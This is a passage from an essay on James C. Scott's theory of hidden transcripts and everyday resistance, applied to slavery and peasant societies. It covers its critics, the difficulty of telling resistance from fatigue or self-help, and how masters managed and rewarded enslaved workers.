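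These listeners need somewhere to meet. OpEdNews' *From Submission to Revolution*, a popular summary of Scott's theory, lists a secluded site among the conditions for frank talk. Many slaves worshipped in "hush arbors," which were thickets or clearings out of earshot of the house. They wanted to hear something other than the sermons that whites arranged for them, which dwelt heavily on obedience. Peter Randolph, who had been enslaved in Virginia, described people gathering in swamps beyond the reach of the patrols. The first to arrive broke branches and bent them toward the meeting place to guide the others. Many former slaves told interviewers in the 1930s that worshippers had turned an iron pot upside down to catch the sound. The pot probably didn't muffle much, but the people who used it were plainly afraid of being overheard.

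Enslaved people also made other secret places for themselves, including the burial grounds and garden plots around the lower Chesapeake Bay that Roane (2018) describes in *Plotting the Black Commons*. In Cuba, a planter and militia officer named Carlos Ghersi complained in 1843 that slaves slipped away along footpaths through the cane during their hours of rest to meet on whichever farm had the least watchful white employees. *Resistance Re-examined* (2009), which quotes his letter, adds that two major slave rebellions broke out in Cuba that year, both near where he lived, but that countless meetings of this kind had nothing to do with confronting masters. Ghersi was trying to alarm his superiors and may not have cared much which meetings were rebellious.

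Scott ranked a slave's possible audiences from least to most secluded, starting with a harsh master, then other whites, then slaves of the same owner, and finally close friends and family. A slave could speak more freely to each successive audience. He might tell everyone in the quarters that the overseer was cruel but tell only his wife that he planned to run away, so one person could take part in several hidden transcripts.

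### How the group polices its members

Slaves could usually see how one of their own behaved toward the master, but the master could seldom hear what slaves said among themselves. In "The Infrapolitics of Subordinate Groups", Scott points out that this let the group punish flatterers as well as informers, with anything from insults to beatings. He compares this with factory workers who pressure a fast colleague to slow down. He also quotes an observer who reported that American slaves thought it a merit to steal without getting caught, and that the vice they hated most was "telling upon one another."

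Peer pressure didn't always prevent informing. In 1836 Douglass and several friends planned to escape from Maryland, and someone gave them away on the morning they were due to leave. Suspicion pointed to Sandy Jenkins, who had joined the plan and then dropped out. Douglass wrote that they all loved him too well to believe it, so they blamed somebody else. The plotters couldn't punish an informer they couldn't identify, and masters had the same trouble finding out who had taken a missing hog.

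### Whether private talk replaces resistance

Masters might have had reason to welcome some of this talk. Scott quotes the sociologist Barrington Moore's view that even fantasies of revenge can help preserve domination, because they use up energy in harmless rhetoric. Prisoners who dream about freedom could be digging a tunnel instead. Douglass thought slaves' Christmas holidays worked somewhat like this and called them "safety-valves," though he meant that a few days of pleasure blunted the urge to rebel and wasn't talking about mock rebellion.

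Scott replied that people treated unjustly in psychological experiments mostly stay angry unless they can hurt the person responsible, and that aggressive fantasy often makes real aggression more likely. He admitted that these findings were inconclusive. His historical objection is better. Many revolts by slaves, serfs and peasants began during festivals, which would be odd if festivals drained off anger. Festivals also came with food, drink and rest, which might do more than the mockery to explain a quiet year after a generous carnival.

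Scott's argument is stronger for poaching, where what villagers said and what they did supported each other. Villagers who told one another that the forest was theirs by custom were also taking rabbits from it. When the authorities prosecuted a blacksmith for breaking down the dam of a new fish pond, they couldn't find a witness within five miles, presumably because few people there thought he had done wrong. Scott therefore called the hidden transcript "a condition of practical resistance rather than a substitute for it." That seems right for poaching, but it doesn't follow that every group that complains in private also resists in practice.

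The safety-valve theory and Scott's own account both treat anger as pressure. *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* compares the hidden transcript to water pressing against a dam, and describes the rare moments when someone declares it in public as "political electricity," a phrase quoted in *The Arts of Resistance*. *Anger in Repressive Regimes* (2004) disputes the idea that long-suppressed anger must eventually explode. Its evidence comes from Central Europe after 1980, where protest often took indirect, satirical and carnival-like forms.

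### Two kinds of disguise

Scott argued that subordinates can get a surprising amount of criticism into the public transcript if they hide either who is speaking or what the speaker means.

Subordinates can speak bluntly when they hide their identity. English villagers, for example, sent gamekeepers unsigned threatening letters. Crowds can wear disguises, as peasants in the French Pyrenees did around 1830 when they dressed as women to chase away the guards who kept them out of the forests. Rumor is even safer, because it needs no identifiable author and anyone who passes it on can claim to be repeating what they heard. As it spreads, it can also change to match what its tellers hope is true. In 1791, slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, told one another that the king had granted them three free days a week and banned the whip, and that the planters were defying him. The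 rumor was false, but a great revolt began that August.

Speakers who can be identified have to be vaguer. Douglass and his fellow plotters sang about being bound for the land of Canaan, and he later explained that "the north was our Canaan." Another of their songs expressed the hope of not staying much longer. Some people who sang it were thinking of death and heaven, while Douglass's group meant escape to a free state. Because the words were the same, a master who heard them had no proof of a plot, and the singers could have pointed to the many pious people who sang the same hymn and meant it literally.

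The trickster tales that slaves told about Brer Rabbit have a similar double use. In the best known, the fox catches the rabbit, who begs him to do anything except throw him into the briar patch. The fox throws him in, and the rabbit, who grew up among briars, escapes. A slave could tell this story in front of the master because it was only about animals, and white children enjoyed the tales too. Other slaves noticed how often the weaker animal won by working out what the stronger one wanted to believe.

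Subordinates use euphemism to disguise a dangerous statement while leaving enough of it for sympathetic listeners to recognize. Sometimes the disguise failed. Thomas Wentworth Higginson, a white officer who commanded a regiment of former slaves in the Civil War, learned from his men that the authorities in Georgetown, South Carolina, had jailed slaves at the outbreak of the war for singing a hymn with the words "We'll soon be free." In the next line, the Lord calls the singers home. A drummer boy explained to Higginson that the whites thought "the Lord" meant the Yankees. The hymn's ambiguity didn't protect the singers because ambiguity only works against authorities who care about proof.

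Scott divides domination into material, status and ideological kinds, which can be combined with the two disguises. He didn't arrange the examples this way, and some would fit in more than one place.

| What people are resisting | Hidden speaker, clear message | Known speaker, ambiguous message |
|---|---|---|
| Material domination: the taking of labor and goods | Threatening letters to gamekeepers; masked crowds in the forest | Green branches hidden in a bundle of dead wood that villagers may lawfully collect |
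| Status domination: humiliation | Gossip with no traceable source | Tales of weak animals that outwit strong ones |
| Ideological domination: claims that the order is just | Rumors that a good king has already granted relief | Hymns about Canaan or the Lord's call |

The ambiguity that protected speakers also makes it hard for historians to tell what they meant. A hymn with an innocent meaning that could satisfy a suspicious master will often satisfy a modern reader too. Douglass told us what he meant, but most singers left no explanation. *Resistance Re-examined* makes the same point about jokes, which one person may tell to defy the boss and another to relax after a hard day.

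### Testing what may be said

Neither side knows exactly how much the other will put up with. Scott compared their contest to guerrilla warfare, in which each side learns the other's strength from small attacks. An unusually angry or reckless person says something slightly ruder than custom allows. If nobody punishes it, others repeat it until it becomes normal, and then someone goes a little further. If the master punishes it, everyone learns that the limit still holds.

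Villagers used the same method to take wood. They were entitled to dead trees, so some secretly cut the bark of living ones below ground level, waited for them to die, and then openly carried them off. Others hid a few green branches in a load of dead wood and added slightly more each time a load went unchallenged, until most of the bundle was green and they had something close to a new right.

Dissident Voice retells Scott's comparison of power to an electric fence around a sheep pasture. The sheep learn to avoid the wire after a few shocks, and keep avoiding it for some time after the farmer forgets to turn on the current. Sooner or later one of them tests it. The fence can therefore keep them in for a while without current, but the farmer can't tell from their behavior whether they still want the grass outside.

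This also explains why rulers like to punish in public. A master who whips an insolent slave in front of the others is mainly addressing them, and they lower their estimate of what they can get away with. Ignoring a small slight can harm a ruler because it raises that estimate. In some societies, high-caste people treated a low-caste man's turban or shoes as the beginning of rebellion, and Scott pointed out that as long as they did so, wearing them was a rebellious act.

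### Thick and thin false consciousness

Scott developed all this in order to attack a particular explanation of why subordinates so rarely rebel. Theorists of hegemony, including Genovese in his work on slavery, had argued that the ruled accept much of the rulers' outlook. Marxists call this "false consciousness" when the outlook conflicts with people's real interests, and Scott divided it into two versions:

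- **Thick false consciousness** means that the ruled believe their subordination is just.
- **Thin false consciousness** means that they believe it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is just.

Scott thought the thick version was plainly wrong for slaves, serfs and untouchables. Much of the evidence for it is deference, which people also show out of fear. American Anthropologist's *From the Archives* traces this reading of deference to the historian E. P. Thompson, who thought the English poor bowed to protect themselves from the gentry. Scott also argued that subordinates can use the rulers' beliefs against them. If a master claims to care for his slaves like a father, a hungry slave can complain that the master is a bad father, even if the slave doesn't believe that anyone ought to own him.

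Occasionally slaves rejected the doctrine to a preacher's face. In 1833 Charles Colcock Jones, a white minister in Georgia, preached to slaves on Paul's letter to Philemon and used it to condemn running away. By his own account, half the audience left, and some of the others told him afterward that there was no such letter in the Bible. Jones wanted slaves to accept his message, so he had little reason to invent their rejection. But this was a single congregation, and he could not find out what the half who stayed believed.

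The thin version is harder to refute, because a person can hate a system and still see no way out of it. In the Vacarme interview, Scott argued against the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who had borrowed from David Hume the idea that people stop wanting what they know they can't have. Scott answered that nobody can control the weather, yet people everywhere curse it. He added that untouchables who have never known another order can imagine one in which they and the Brahmins change places, or one with no untouchables.

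The weather comparison is a good reply to Hume, but it weakens the case for thin false consciousness less than Scott seems to have thought. People who curse the rain don't try to stop it. If slaves thought of slavery as they thought of rain, they could have complained every night and still never looked for a way to end it. Those who imagined a world without masters may also not have expected to live in one.

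The false rumors are better evidence. Tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica rebelled in December 1831, many of them believing that the king had already freed them and that the planters were hiding the news. People convinced that slavery was permanent would not have believed this so readily. If anything, the rebels overrated their chances. But a few revolts don't show what slaves expected in the long years between them, and their expectations may well have changed with the news.

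In what he called a "paper-thin" theory of hegemony, Scott allowed that people might sincerely accept a low position under either of two conditions, neither of which plantation slaves met. People might accept it if they had a good chance of holding the high position later, as young men do where elders hold authority. They might also accept it if rulers kept them isolated from each other and under nearly constant watch, because no hidden transcript could then form.

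### Three objections

In *Everyday metaphors of power*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (1990) objected to the picture of the person on which the theory rests. He argued that scholars of resistance keep dividing power into persuasion, which works on the mind, and coercion, which works on the body. This division lets Scott picture a peasant whose body obeys while the mind stays free. Mitchell thought that much modern domination is neither persuasion nor coercion, because it is built into the ordinary working of economic and social life. In Sedaka, for example, once the combine harvesters came, a landowner didn't have to threaten a laborer or win him over. There was less work, and the laborer had to live with that whatever he thought in private.

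Scott partly answers Mitchell's criticism. He counted poaching and pilfering as part of the hidden transcript and rejected any "inadmissible wall" between what people think and say and what they do, so he didn't locate resistance only in the mind. But most of Mitchell's criticism still holds. A theory about whether people mean their obedience can't explain much about arrangements that need no obedience, so it applies much better to a slave under an overseer than to a laborer at a machine.

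*Not quite seeing like James C. Scott* summarizes a critique by Susan Gal, a linguistic anthropologist. Gal argued that people also follow conventions when they express anger or grief among friends, so a performance in private is no more the authentic self than one in public. She was responding to the impression *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* can give that people perform for the powerful and become themselves at home. She also disliked the word "transcript," which suggests a neutral record of what someone said, even though the person who makes the transcript usually has power.

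Her objection is more serious given how slaves in the quarters dealt with informers. Scott dismisses a slave's praise of his master because the slave had reason to fear the master. But a slave who privately thought his master fair had reason to fear the other slaves, so by the same logic we should be wary of his silence, or of his joining in when they cursed the master. Zirakzadeh (2017), in *Listening, Unlike a State*, similarly complains that Scott's idea draws attention away from how people in these offstage settings deal with their own disagreements. Ortner, in *Resistance and the Problem of Ethnographic Refusal*, makes the related argument that many influential studies of resistance made too little effort to understand their subjects' world from within.

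Scott conceded much of this to Vacarme, agreeing that he had given too little attention to rivalry within subordinate groups. He also said that the search for one "true" hidden transcript was misguided. A dominated group has its own powerful members, who silence some opinions, and those they silence develop another hidden transcript. If so, what slaves said in the quarters is evidence of what they could safely say there. It is still valuable evidence when they took risks to say it. People who walked miles to a swamp at night, knowing that patrols might whip them, probably weren't going just to please their neighbors.

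Charles Tilly, a sociologist who reviewed Scott's book in 1991, raised the problem that any outcome could fit its argument. Revolt can be explained as the hidden transcript coming into the open, and quiet as prudence. If a researcher hears no complaints even in private, perhaps he hasn't gained the subordinates' trust. *Resistance Re-examined* opens with a friend at a party in Havana who said that for Scott everything is resistance. Herzfeld (2005), in *Political optics and the occlusion of intimate knowledge*, also found that Scott stretched the term too far.

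### What would show that consent was real

Scott gave a test that could prove his theory wrong. He told Vacarme that public deference proves nothing about consent, and that we can infer consent only if people show the same signs of it when their rulers can't see them.

Whether a villager's silence is evidence of consent depends on how much he trusts the listener. Suppose, with invented figures, that a villager who accepts the landlord's authority has a 90% chance of voicing no complaint to a trusted friend, while one who resents it has a 20% chance. Silence is then four and a half times as likely from the first villager, so it is decent evidence of consent. But if the listener is a researcher they don't know, and both villagers have a 90% chance of keeping quiet, their silence isn't evidence either way. A defender of Scott therefore has to say before a study how much trust would make silence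 count as evidence of consent, rather than decide after it finds no complaints that the villagers didn't trust the researcher.

Researchers can check what people say against what they do when monitoring lapses. Scott notes that tithe payments in a French province collapsed when war drew the local garrison away. If the peasants had kept paying without enforcement, that would have been good evidence that they thought the tithe was fair. The collapse is weaker evidence that they thought it unfair, because many people who approve of a tax will still avoid paying it if they can.

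Even good evidence of what subordinates say in private can support two readings. Douglass reported that when Lloyd's slaves met those of a neighbor, Jacob Jepson, they often quarreled about whose master was the better man. Lloyd's slaves boasted that he could buy and sell Jepson, and Jepson's boasted that he could whip Lloyd. The quarrels usually ended in a fight. They did not require a white audience, so by Scott's test the slaves had absorbed some of the slaveholders' ideas about what made a man great. Yet Douglass added that they thought it bad enough to be a slave, and a further disgrace to be a poor man's slave.

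## How historians tell resistance from self-help, fatigue and compliance

If a slave's hoe broke, the slave might have smashed it on purpose, the handle might have been rotten, or the slave might have been too tired to notice a rock. The master was left with a broken hoe in each case. Likewise, a slave could work a row slowly because of anger, hunger, illness or poor training, and a missing hog might have been stolen or might have wandered off. Slaves who resisted also hid the true cause when they could.

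A pattern is better evidence than a single incident, but it is still hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that the slaves on a plantation break forty hoes a year, and that stony soil and cheap handles would account for thirty. A historian could then say that about ten breakages need another explanation, without knowing which ten. It is harder to estimate how many hoes would break from soil and poor handles alone. Records from a nearby farm with free laborers might help, but free laborers were probably better fed and may also have broken tools on purpose. Hungry, exhausted people have more accidents, so some of the ten may not have been deliberate.

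A person can also work badly for several reasons at once. Aytac (2023), in *In Defense of Shirking in Capitalist Firms*, cites research on modern workers that strongly linked deliberately bad work to poor training, low-quality equipment and conflict with other people. If slaves were similar, a bad hoe was more likely to break by itself and also more likely to make its user stop caring whether it broke. The same research found less shirking among workers who thought their workplace was fair. Aytac defends shirking as resistance to managers, but concedes that such resistance is very hard to tell from selfish free-riding because people hide both.

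### What the sources miss

Slaveholders' diaries and letters both understate and overstate resistance. A planter could record only what he noticed, so his papers leave out the resistance that workers hid most successfully. He could also blame his slaves for losses caused by bad weather, bad seed or his own mismanagement. An overseer with a poor crop had even more reason to blame them, because otherwise he would have to blame himself.

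Sometimes two accounts of the same incident survive. *Selling Themselves* (Schiller, 2009) compares letters about a fight in October 1850 at Poplar Plains, a North Carolina plantation. Peter, an enslaved man who ran the plantation for its absent owner, James Cathcart Johnston, wrote that he had reprimanded Josiah, another enslaved man, for sloppy work and that Josiah had threatened him with an axe. Johnston's cousin James Sawyer, who was living there, wrote that Peter had raised a heavy bar first, that Josiah had reached for the axe to defend himself, and that Peter had then gone for a gun. Both men wrote that Josiah ran away.

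According to Peter, Josiah did bad work and defied the man in charge. According to Sawyer, Josiah ran because he was afraid of being shot. Sawyer wanted to discredit Peter, and Peter risked losing his position and perhaps being sold, so neither is a neutral witness. Schiller doubts that Peter threatened to shoot anyone, and suspects that Josiah was exploiting the rivalry between the two men. If Sawyer had been away that month, we would have only Peter's letter and might well have classed Josiah as a rebel.

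Official records have a different bias. Scott noted that governments seldom publicize quiet evasion, because doing so would reveal that their policies were unpopular and their authority weak. He advised historians to look for indirect signs, such as falling grain deliveries, unexplained declines in livestock or missed conscription quotas. These signs show changes in evasion much better than its overall level. If peasants hide a tenth of the crop every year for fifty years, the hiding causes no drop in deliveries. Failed efforts are also easy to miss. Eller's *Into the Hills* describes how hard it is to reconstruct people's responses to repression in the Caribbean after emancipation, some of which achieved nothing.

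The interviews of the 1930s often supply the motives that planters' papers lack. But anyone who could remember slavery in 1937 was over seventy and had usually been a child when it ended. The South was segregated and most of the interviewers were white, which gave former slaves a reason to tone down complaints about their masters. This probably makes resistance look rarer than it was. Seventy years of retelling may have had the opposite effect, since families like to repeat stories in which the slave outwits the master. The interviews also leave out people who were killed for their defiance.

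Witnesses could also be wrong about other people's motives. Nancy Williams, interviewed in 1937, remembered her father as a mean man who had once tied her in a sack in the smokehouse and beaten her. He held a position of trust under their master, and while he held it she had pocket money and some protection. After the master died, the heir hired her out to a poor white man. Schiller suggests that her father had hardened himself partly to protect his family. This is a guess, but as a child Williams would have had difficulty judging his motives.

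Historians therefore use these sources for purposes their creators didn't intend. They call this reading "against the grain," a phrase from the social theorist Walter Benjamin. In *Walter Benjamin, Walter Johnson, and Reading Early African-American History “Against the Grain”*, Brenner credits the historian Thavolia Glymph with making the 1930s interviews more usable by analyzing their biases.

### Three tests

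Even with perfect sources, scholars would disagree about what counts as resistance. Scott's definition requires intention, and he assumed that resisters think a demand is unjust but are afraid to say so openly. He thought an act almost certainly qualified, even if historians couldn't tell what the individual was thinking, if it belonged to an established pattern, the surrounding popular culture treated it as just, and domination ruled out most other ways of objecting. He doubted that middle-class tax evaders could easily meet these conditions, because they can usually lobby or hire a lawyer.

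This test works better for groups than for individuals. If everyone in the quarters says that taking from the master is fair, historians can't tell a thief who cares nothing about fairness from his neighbors.

In *Conceptualizing Resistance*, the sociologists Hollander and Einwohner (2004) reviewed how scholars used the word and found that they disagreed mainly about whether the actor must intend to resist and whether other people must recognize the act as resistance. Their typology therefore classifies acts by whether the actor meant to resist, whether the target saw the act as resistance, and whether an outside observer does. Historians can't use it to determine what a dead person intended, but they can use it to identify which of these three questions they disagree on in a particular case.

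In *Dimensions of Everyday Resistance*, Johansson and Vinthagen (2014) objected that defining resistance by motive gives too much weight to what people are conscious of. They define everyday resistance as a routine practice that could undermine power and involves no formal organization or public political claims. Researchers using this definition ask who resists, whom they resist, where, when and how, and leave motive aside. Johansson and Vinthagen also do not require resistance to succeed, since it sometimes strengthens the power it opposes.

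Their approach suits cases like the spirit possessions in Aihwa Ong's 1987 study of Malay factory women, which the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology cites. Spirits seemed to possess the women on the factory floor, which released them from work for a while, and Ong interpreted this as unconscious resistance to their male supervisors. A woman who sincerely believed a spirit had seized her did not intend to resist anyone, so a test based on intention would exclude her.

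But a test that ignores motive may count too many acts as resistance. In a note, Scott compared everyday resistance to driving at 60 miles an hour where the limit is 55, which drivers can do because the police can't stop everyone. Drivers do this routinely, without organizing, and gradually wear down the law. Scott can exclude drivers who think the limit is fair. It is less clear how Johansson and Vinthagen would exclude them, and they say they are not aiming for precision, because they think the field is too young for it.

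### A hungry man takes a pig

The tests give different results for a simple case in which a hungry slave takes one of his master's pigs at night and his family eats it. The versions in the table differ in what the slave thinks, what his neighbors think and what the master concludes.

| What happened | Scott | Hollander and Einwohner | Johansson and Vinthagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| His neighbors all take pigs and think it fair. He thinks only about his hunger. The master blames wolves. | Probably resistance, because of the shared pattern | Not intended, and not recognized by the master, though a historian may recognize it | Resistance, because it is a routine practice |
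| He takes one pig out of spite after a whipping and never tells anyone. The master blames wolves. | Fits the definition, but no historian could show it | Intended, but recognized by nobody else | Doubtful, because he did it only once |
| He takes pigs regularly out of hunger, though he and his neighbors think it a sin. The master whips him for defiance. | Probably not resistance, because nobody thinks the master's claim unjust | Not intended, but recognized by the master | Resistance, because it is a routine practice |

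The best test depends on what the historian wants to know. Historians can add up a master's losses knowing only that a pig is missing, but they need to know why a man took the pig to predict what he would do if his rations improved or the patrols stopped.

A change in rations can provide some evidence of why slaves stole. The slaves of the Georgia judge who handed out his keys stopped stealing once they were full, which suggests they hadn't been stealing mainly to hurt him. But they would have stopped whether they had stolen from plain hunger or because they believed a master owed his slaves enough to eat, so the judge's experiment can't separate hunger from a grievance about food.

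### Whether everything has become resistance

Some historians have dealt with the problem of motive by counting nearly everything as resistance. Schiller complains that the concept has become "far too elastic," since scholars have applied it to slaves trading, practicing medicine, playing dumb and even committing infanticide. Philip Morgan justified leaving a chapter on resistance out of *Slave Counterpoint*, his study of slave culture, by saying that the whole book was about resistance. Wilma King called it a major act of resistance when parents taught their children to defer to whites while keeping their self-respect, a use of the term so broad that it seems to exclude almost nothing a slave could do.

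The historian David Brion Davis, whom Schiller quotes, thought this emphasis left basic facts about slavery unexplained. Slave prices in the South rose through the 1850s, and two or three white men could control a hundred or two hundred people on an isolated plantation. Buyers would not have kept paying more for people they expected to get little work from. The prices don't measure how much more those people might have produced if they had held nothing back.

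Schiller prefers to speak of survival strategies, which slaves taught one another and which included both defiance and compliance. He thinks the threat of sale disciplined slaves at least as effectively as the whip. Traders and owners moved more than a million people out of the seaboard South before the Civil War, and anyone with a family risked being separated from it.

Two letters to Rice Ballard, a slave trader turned planter, show what people could write under this threat. An enslaved woman named Virginia wrote to him in 1853. She had two children by his business partner, Samuel Boyd, and was pregnant with a third. Boyd's wife had persuaded the men to sell Virginia and her children. Virginia appealed to Ballard's sympathy for people in distress and asked him to relent, or at least to keep the family together. She promised to work her "finger ends off" to buy her children. Ballard refused.

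A year later Delia, who worked in Ballard's house in Louisville, asked him to buy her husband, Henry. Henry's owner had sold him to a speculator who planned to take him to the Deep South. Delia signed herself "Your exceedingly humble servant" and appealed to Ballard as an honorable man. She had nobody better to ask, and may or may not have known that Ballard and his trading partners had joked in their letters about raping enslaved women before selling them.

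These letters are hard to call resistance. Both women were trying to change what a slaveholder would do, and Scott's definition does include claims to charity. Yet they asked openly and offered obedience in return. Schiller points out that when someone did talk her way off the auction block, the traders found somebody else to sell, so her success did not weaken slavery. We can't tell from the letters whether the humility was sincere, because Virginia and Delia would have had to write humbly either way. Schiller suspects that they lost some self-respect by writing this way, even if they were acting.

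Some slaves protected themselves by harming other slaves. Charles Colcock Jones, the minister whose congregation had walked out on his sermon, also owned three rice plantations. Catoe, the enslaved supervisor of one of them, repeatedly reported his own brother Cash for swearing and bad temper, and criticized Cash's wife, Phoebe. Jones eventually sold the couple and their children, partly because of these reports, and their eldest daughter died of pneumonia on the way to the New Orleans market. Catoe kept his own family together. Schiller thinks Catoe was trying to survive as well as betraying his brother, which historians would miss if they looked only for resisters and saw him only as a traitor.

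### Agency and resistance

In *On Agency* (2003), Walter Johnson, a historian of slavery, argued that historians overused "resistance" because they confused it with humanity and agency. They wanted to show that slaves were human, took being human to mean having agency, the capacity to choose and act for oneself, and then treated any sign of agency as resistance to a system that denied it. But Catoe exercised agency when he informed on his brother. Slaves also felt cold, made jokes and loved one another, and Johnson thought slavery shaped all of this without making it either submission or revolt. He also objected to presenting slaves' humanity as a discovery, since this reopens a question that only racists had thought worth asking.

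Johnson's essay usefully distinguishes breaking a tool from leading a revolt, as Nat Turner did. Both are forms of agency, but they have different causes and consequences, and historians who call a broken tool an "implicit threat" to slavery rarely explain how it could have become an explicit one. Johnson wanted them to study how slaves decided whom to trust. Covering for a friend or feeding a runaway might matter more than the labor the master lost, because people who had done these things for each other could later attempt something larger.

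Johnson politely did not cite the books whose sentences he criticized, though he offered the references to anyone who asked. The omission makes it harder to judge how common the confusion was. He also criticized some of his own earlier work. The *Journal of Social History*, which had published the essay, returned to it twenty years later. Satia (2024), in *The Forgotten Dreams of History-from-Below*, argues that agency had more radical origins than its later academic uses suggest, because anticolonial thinkers in the mid-twentieth century had used it to challenge the idea of the self-contained individual. Winant (2024), in *Longing and Hope and Sadness and Anger*, is closer to Johnson and warns that the concept can make slavery look like just a flaw in a liberal society.

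Defenders of a broad definition of resistance reply, as Scott warned, that counting only open struggle may measure the level of repression rather than people's will to resist. Scott observed that more than one peasantry had organized openly until the authorities crushed it, and had then turned to petty acts of resistance, usually with the same aims.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks resistance must be organized or revolutionary, but a weak one to Schiller, who accepts that covert defiance is resistance and objects to counting submission as resistance too. A very broad count also has a measurement problem. Slaves will take more pigs when rations fall or someone forgets to lock the pen, so the number of stolen pigs reflects hunger and opportunity as well as the will to resist.

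The anthropologist Abu-Lughod (1990) thought scholars, including herself, had been too ready to treat every small defiance as proof that power was failing and the human spirit was free. In *The Romance of Resistance*, she proposed treating resistance instead as a "diagnostic of power," which means using what people resist to find out what controls them.

Abu-Lughod's evidence came from Bedouin families in Egypt's Western Desert. One old woman described how, at least sixty years earlier, she had fought an arranged marriage by tipping a pot of black tent dye over herself and, she said, going twelve days without food. Her family eventually gave up. The story shows that male elders controlled marriage but that a determined girl could sometimes defeat them. By the 1980s, young women were defying their grandmothers by buying negligees. They wanted to please husbands whose wages they increasingly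 depended on, so the purchases weakened their elders' control but strengthened their husbands'. Abu-Lughod warned against crediting these women with a feminist politics they didn't have.

Her method requires less evidence of motive than Scott's does, because some mistakes about motive don't invalidate its findings. A historian who mistook an exhausted slave's slow hoeing for defiance would still learn that the master was demanding a great deal of work, but would wrongly expect the slave to hoe just as slowly after a good night's sleep.

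## How masters responded and what the resistance cost them

A master lost the same amount of work whether a slave hoed cotton slowly out of defiance or exhaustion. He could try to get more work out of the slave by hurting or rewarding him, and the economist Stefano Fenoaltea thought the better choice depended on the job. His *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984) distinguishes work that mostly takes effort, such as hauling stone, from work that mostly takes care, such as pruning a vine. An overseer can see at a glance whether a man is hauling, but bad pruning, like careless hoeing, may not show until much later.

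Whipping is good at making people work hard, but it has two disadvantages when a job takes care. First, frightened or angry people do delicate work badly. Fenoaltea drew on psychological research suggesting that anger makes people better at physical tasks but not at mental ones, and pointed to soldiers who are too frightened under fire to use their rifles. Second, a whipped worker may want revenge, and careful work gives him many chances to do damage that looks like an accident.

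Suppose, with invented figures, that driving either a field hand or a carpenter with the whip costs a planter five cents a day in supervision. The field hand hoes thirty cents' worth more a day but ruins five cents' worth of cotton plants, so after supervision the planter gains twenty cents. The carpenter does ten cents' worth more, but on one day in a hundred the whip makes him careless or angry enough to spoil a job worth fifty dollars. That loss averages fifty cents a day, so after supervision the planter loses forty-five cents. He would do better to stop using the whip on the carpenter and pay him a few cents for good work.

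The danger grows with the value of what the worker handles. Fenoaltea estimates that an American slave in 1860 worked with about $600 of land, buildings, animals and equipment, of which only about $200 was easy to damage. The average slave was worth four times that $200. In a Roman vineyard, an ordinary slave could tend vines that had cost about five times his own price to establish.

Roman advice to landowners fits this difference. Columella, who wrote a farming manual in the first century, advised against using chain gangs and wanted overseers who could manage slaves without cruelty. He recommended letting slaves stay in the infirmary even when they were pretending to be ill. A cotton planter might also excuse a valuable slave whose illness he doubted, for fear of killing him. The vineyard owner had a further reason, since a slave's resentment would do him more harm than a few lost days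 of work.

Fenoaltea found a similar pattern in mining and manufacturing. At the silver mines of Potosí, in present-day Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore while free men did the skilled work at the seam. Ironmasters in Maryland and Virginia seem to have preferred paying their slaves to whipping them, unlike mine operators there. Dari-Mattiacci's *Slavery and Information* (2013) presents a related model based on what the master can't observe and compares it with evidence from Rome and the Atlantic world. In both, masters were more likely to free slaves whose work was hard to monitor.

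This is decent support for the theory, but slaves in such jobs also tended to live in towns and could often earn money, which made it easier to buy their freedom. Some masters also had motives besides profit. John McDonogh of New Orleans let his skilled building workers buy their freedom, and turned down $5,000 for a man he was willing to free for $600. Fenoaltea thought this looked more like philanthropy than business.

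In the 1850s, American masters freed about six in every ten thousand slaves a year. Fenoaltea's figures for the late Roman Republic imply a rate seven to nine times as high. Differences in the kind of work slaves did can explain only part of this gap, because by the 1850s most southern states had laws that made it difficult to free a slave.

If the theory is right, everyday resistance gave the most leverage to people who handled valuable things and whose mistakes took time to show. A master who understood the danger would try to win their good will with cash, privileges or freedom, so his records would show their leverage in these rewards, and not necessarily in more spoiled work. Field hands could break hoes for years without getting better treatment, because hoes were cheap.

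Rewards could also backfire. When Frederick Douglass worked as a ship's caulker in Baltimore, he had to hand over his wages to his master every week. If he brought in six dollars, his master sometimes gave him back six cents to encourage him. Douglass took this as an admission that he had a right to the whole six dollars.

### Gangs, tasks and account books

Most slaves in the American South did field work, where planters usually profited from driving them hard. The National Humanities Center describes how planters using the gang system split cultivation into simple jobs that slaves did in lockstep. A white overseer or a Black driver (a foreman, usually a slave himself) watched them and carried a whip. Working in lockstep made a single slow worker easy to spot, but the pace of the whole line depended largely on the driver.

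Owners therefore had to control their drivers as well. Peter Randolph, who described the secret worship meetings in the Virginia swamps, was the son of a driver whose master made him flog men, women and children. Randolph thought his father cruel until he concluded that his father had no choice. Schiller describes another driver, George Skipwith, whom the planter John Hartwell Cocke had already demoted from overseer. In 1851 Cocke sent Skipwith from Alabama to a plantation in Mississippi to stop him from disrupting the others.

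In the lowcountry, the coastal strip of South Carolina and Georgia, planters who grew rice and long-fibered Sea Island cotton often used the task system instead. As the historian Edward Baptist explains in *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (2015), each slave had a fixed amount to do in a day, such as a certain number of rice seedlings to replant. Anyone who finished early could go home, work in the garden or help relatives with their tasks. A slave who worked slowly lost his own evening, and the master had less supervising to do because he only had to check the result.

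Baptist writes that tasks hardly grew before emancipation, partly because long-established slave communities opposed any increase. If so, this limit was one of the most durable gains American slaves made without open revolt. The historian Philip Morgan thought planters adopted the task system because it got more work out of people. Both may be right, since a planter who raised the task would have risked losing the willing work he got in return for free evenings.

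On inland plantations that grew upland cotton, slaves planted and hoed in gangs but picked individually, and their cotton was weighed daily. Absentee owners often made their overseers record every weight. From 1847 they could buy a printed account book designed by Thomas Affleck, which became the most popular of its kind. According to Olmstead and Rhode (2020), in *Slave Productivity in Cotton Picking*, it had pages for each person's daily picking and forms for the slaves' names, ages, market values, births and deaths.

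Caitlin Rosenthal, a historian of management, argued in *Accounting for Slavery* (2018) that planters could manage by numbers like this partly because their workers couldn't quit. Northern factory owners, by contrast, kept losing the workers they had measured. In *Slavery versus Labor*, Dari-Mattiacci and de Oliveira (2021) likewise list the slave's inability to leave and the power to punish physically among the advantages slavery gave an employer.

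With an account book, a master could quickly see that someone had picked less than last week, but not how much she might have picked if she had never held back. Olmstead and Rhode suggest that an experienced picker could judge when she was close to a target, and might then give extra cotton to someone with a light load or leave it in the field to collect later. The recorded weights cluster at 100, 200 and 300 pounds, which could mean that pickers stopped at a target, or just that overseers preferred to record round numbers.

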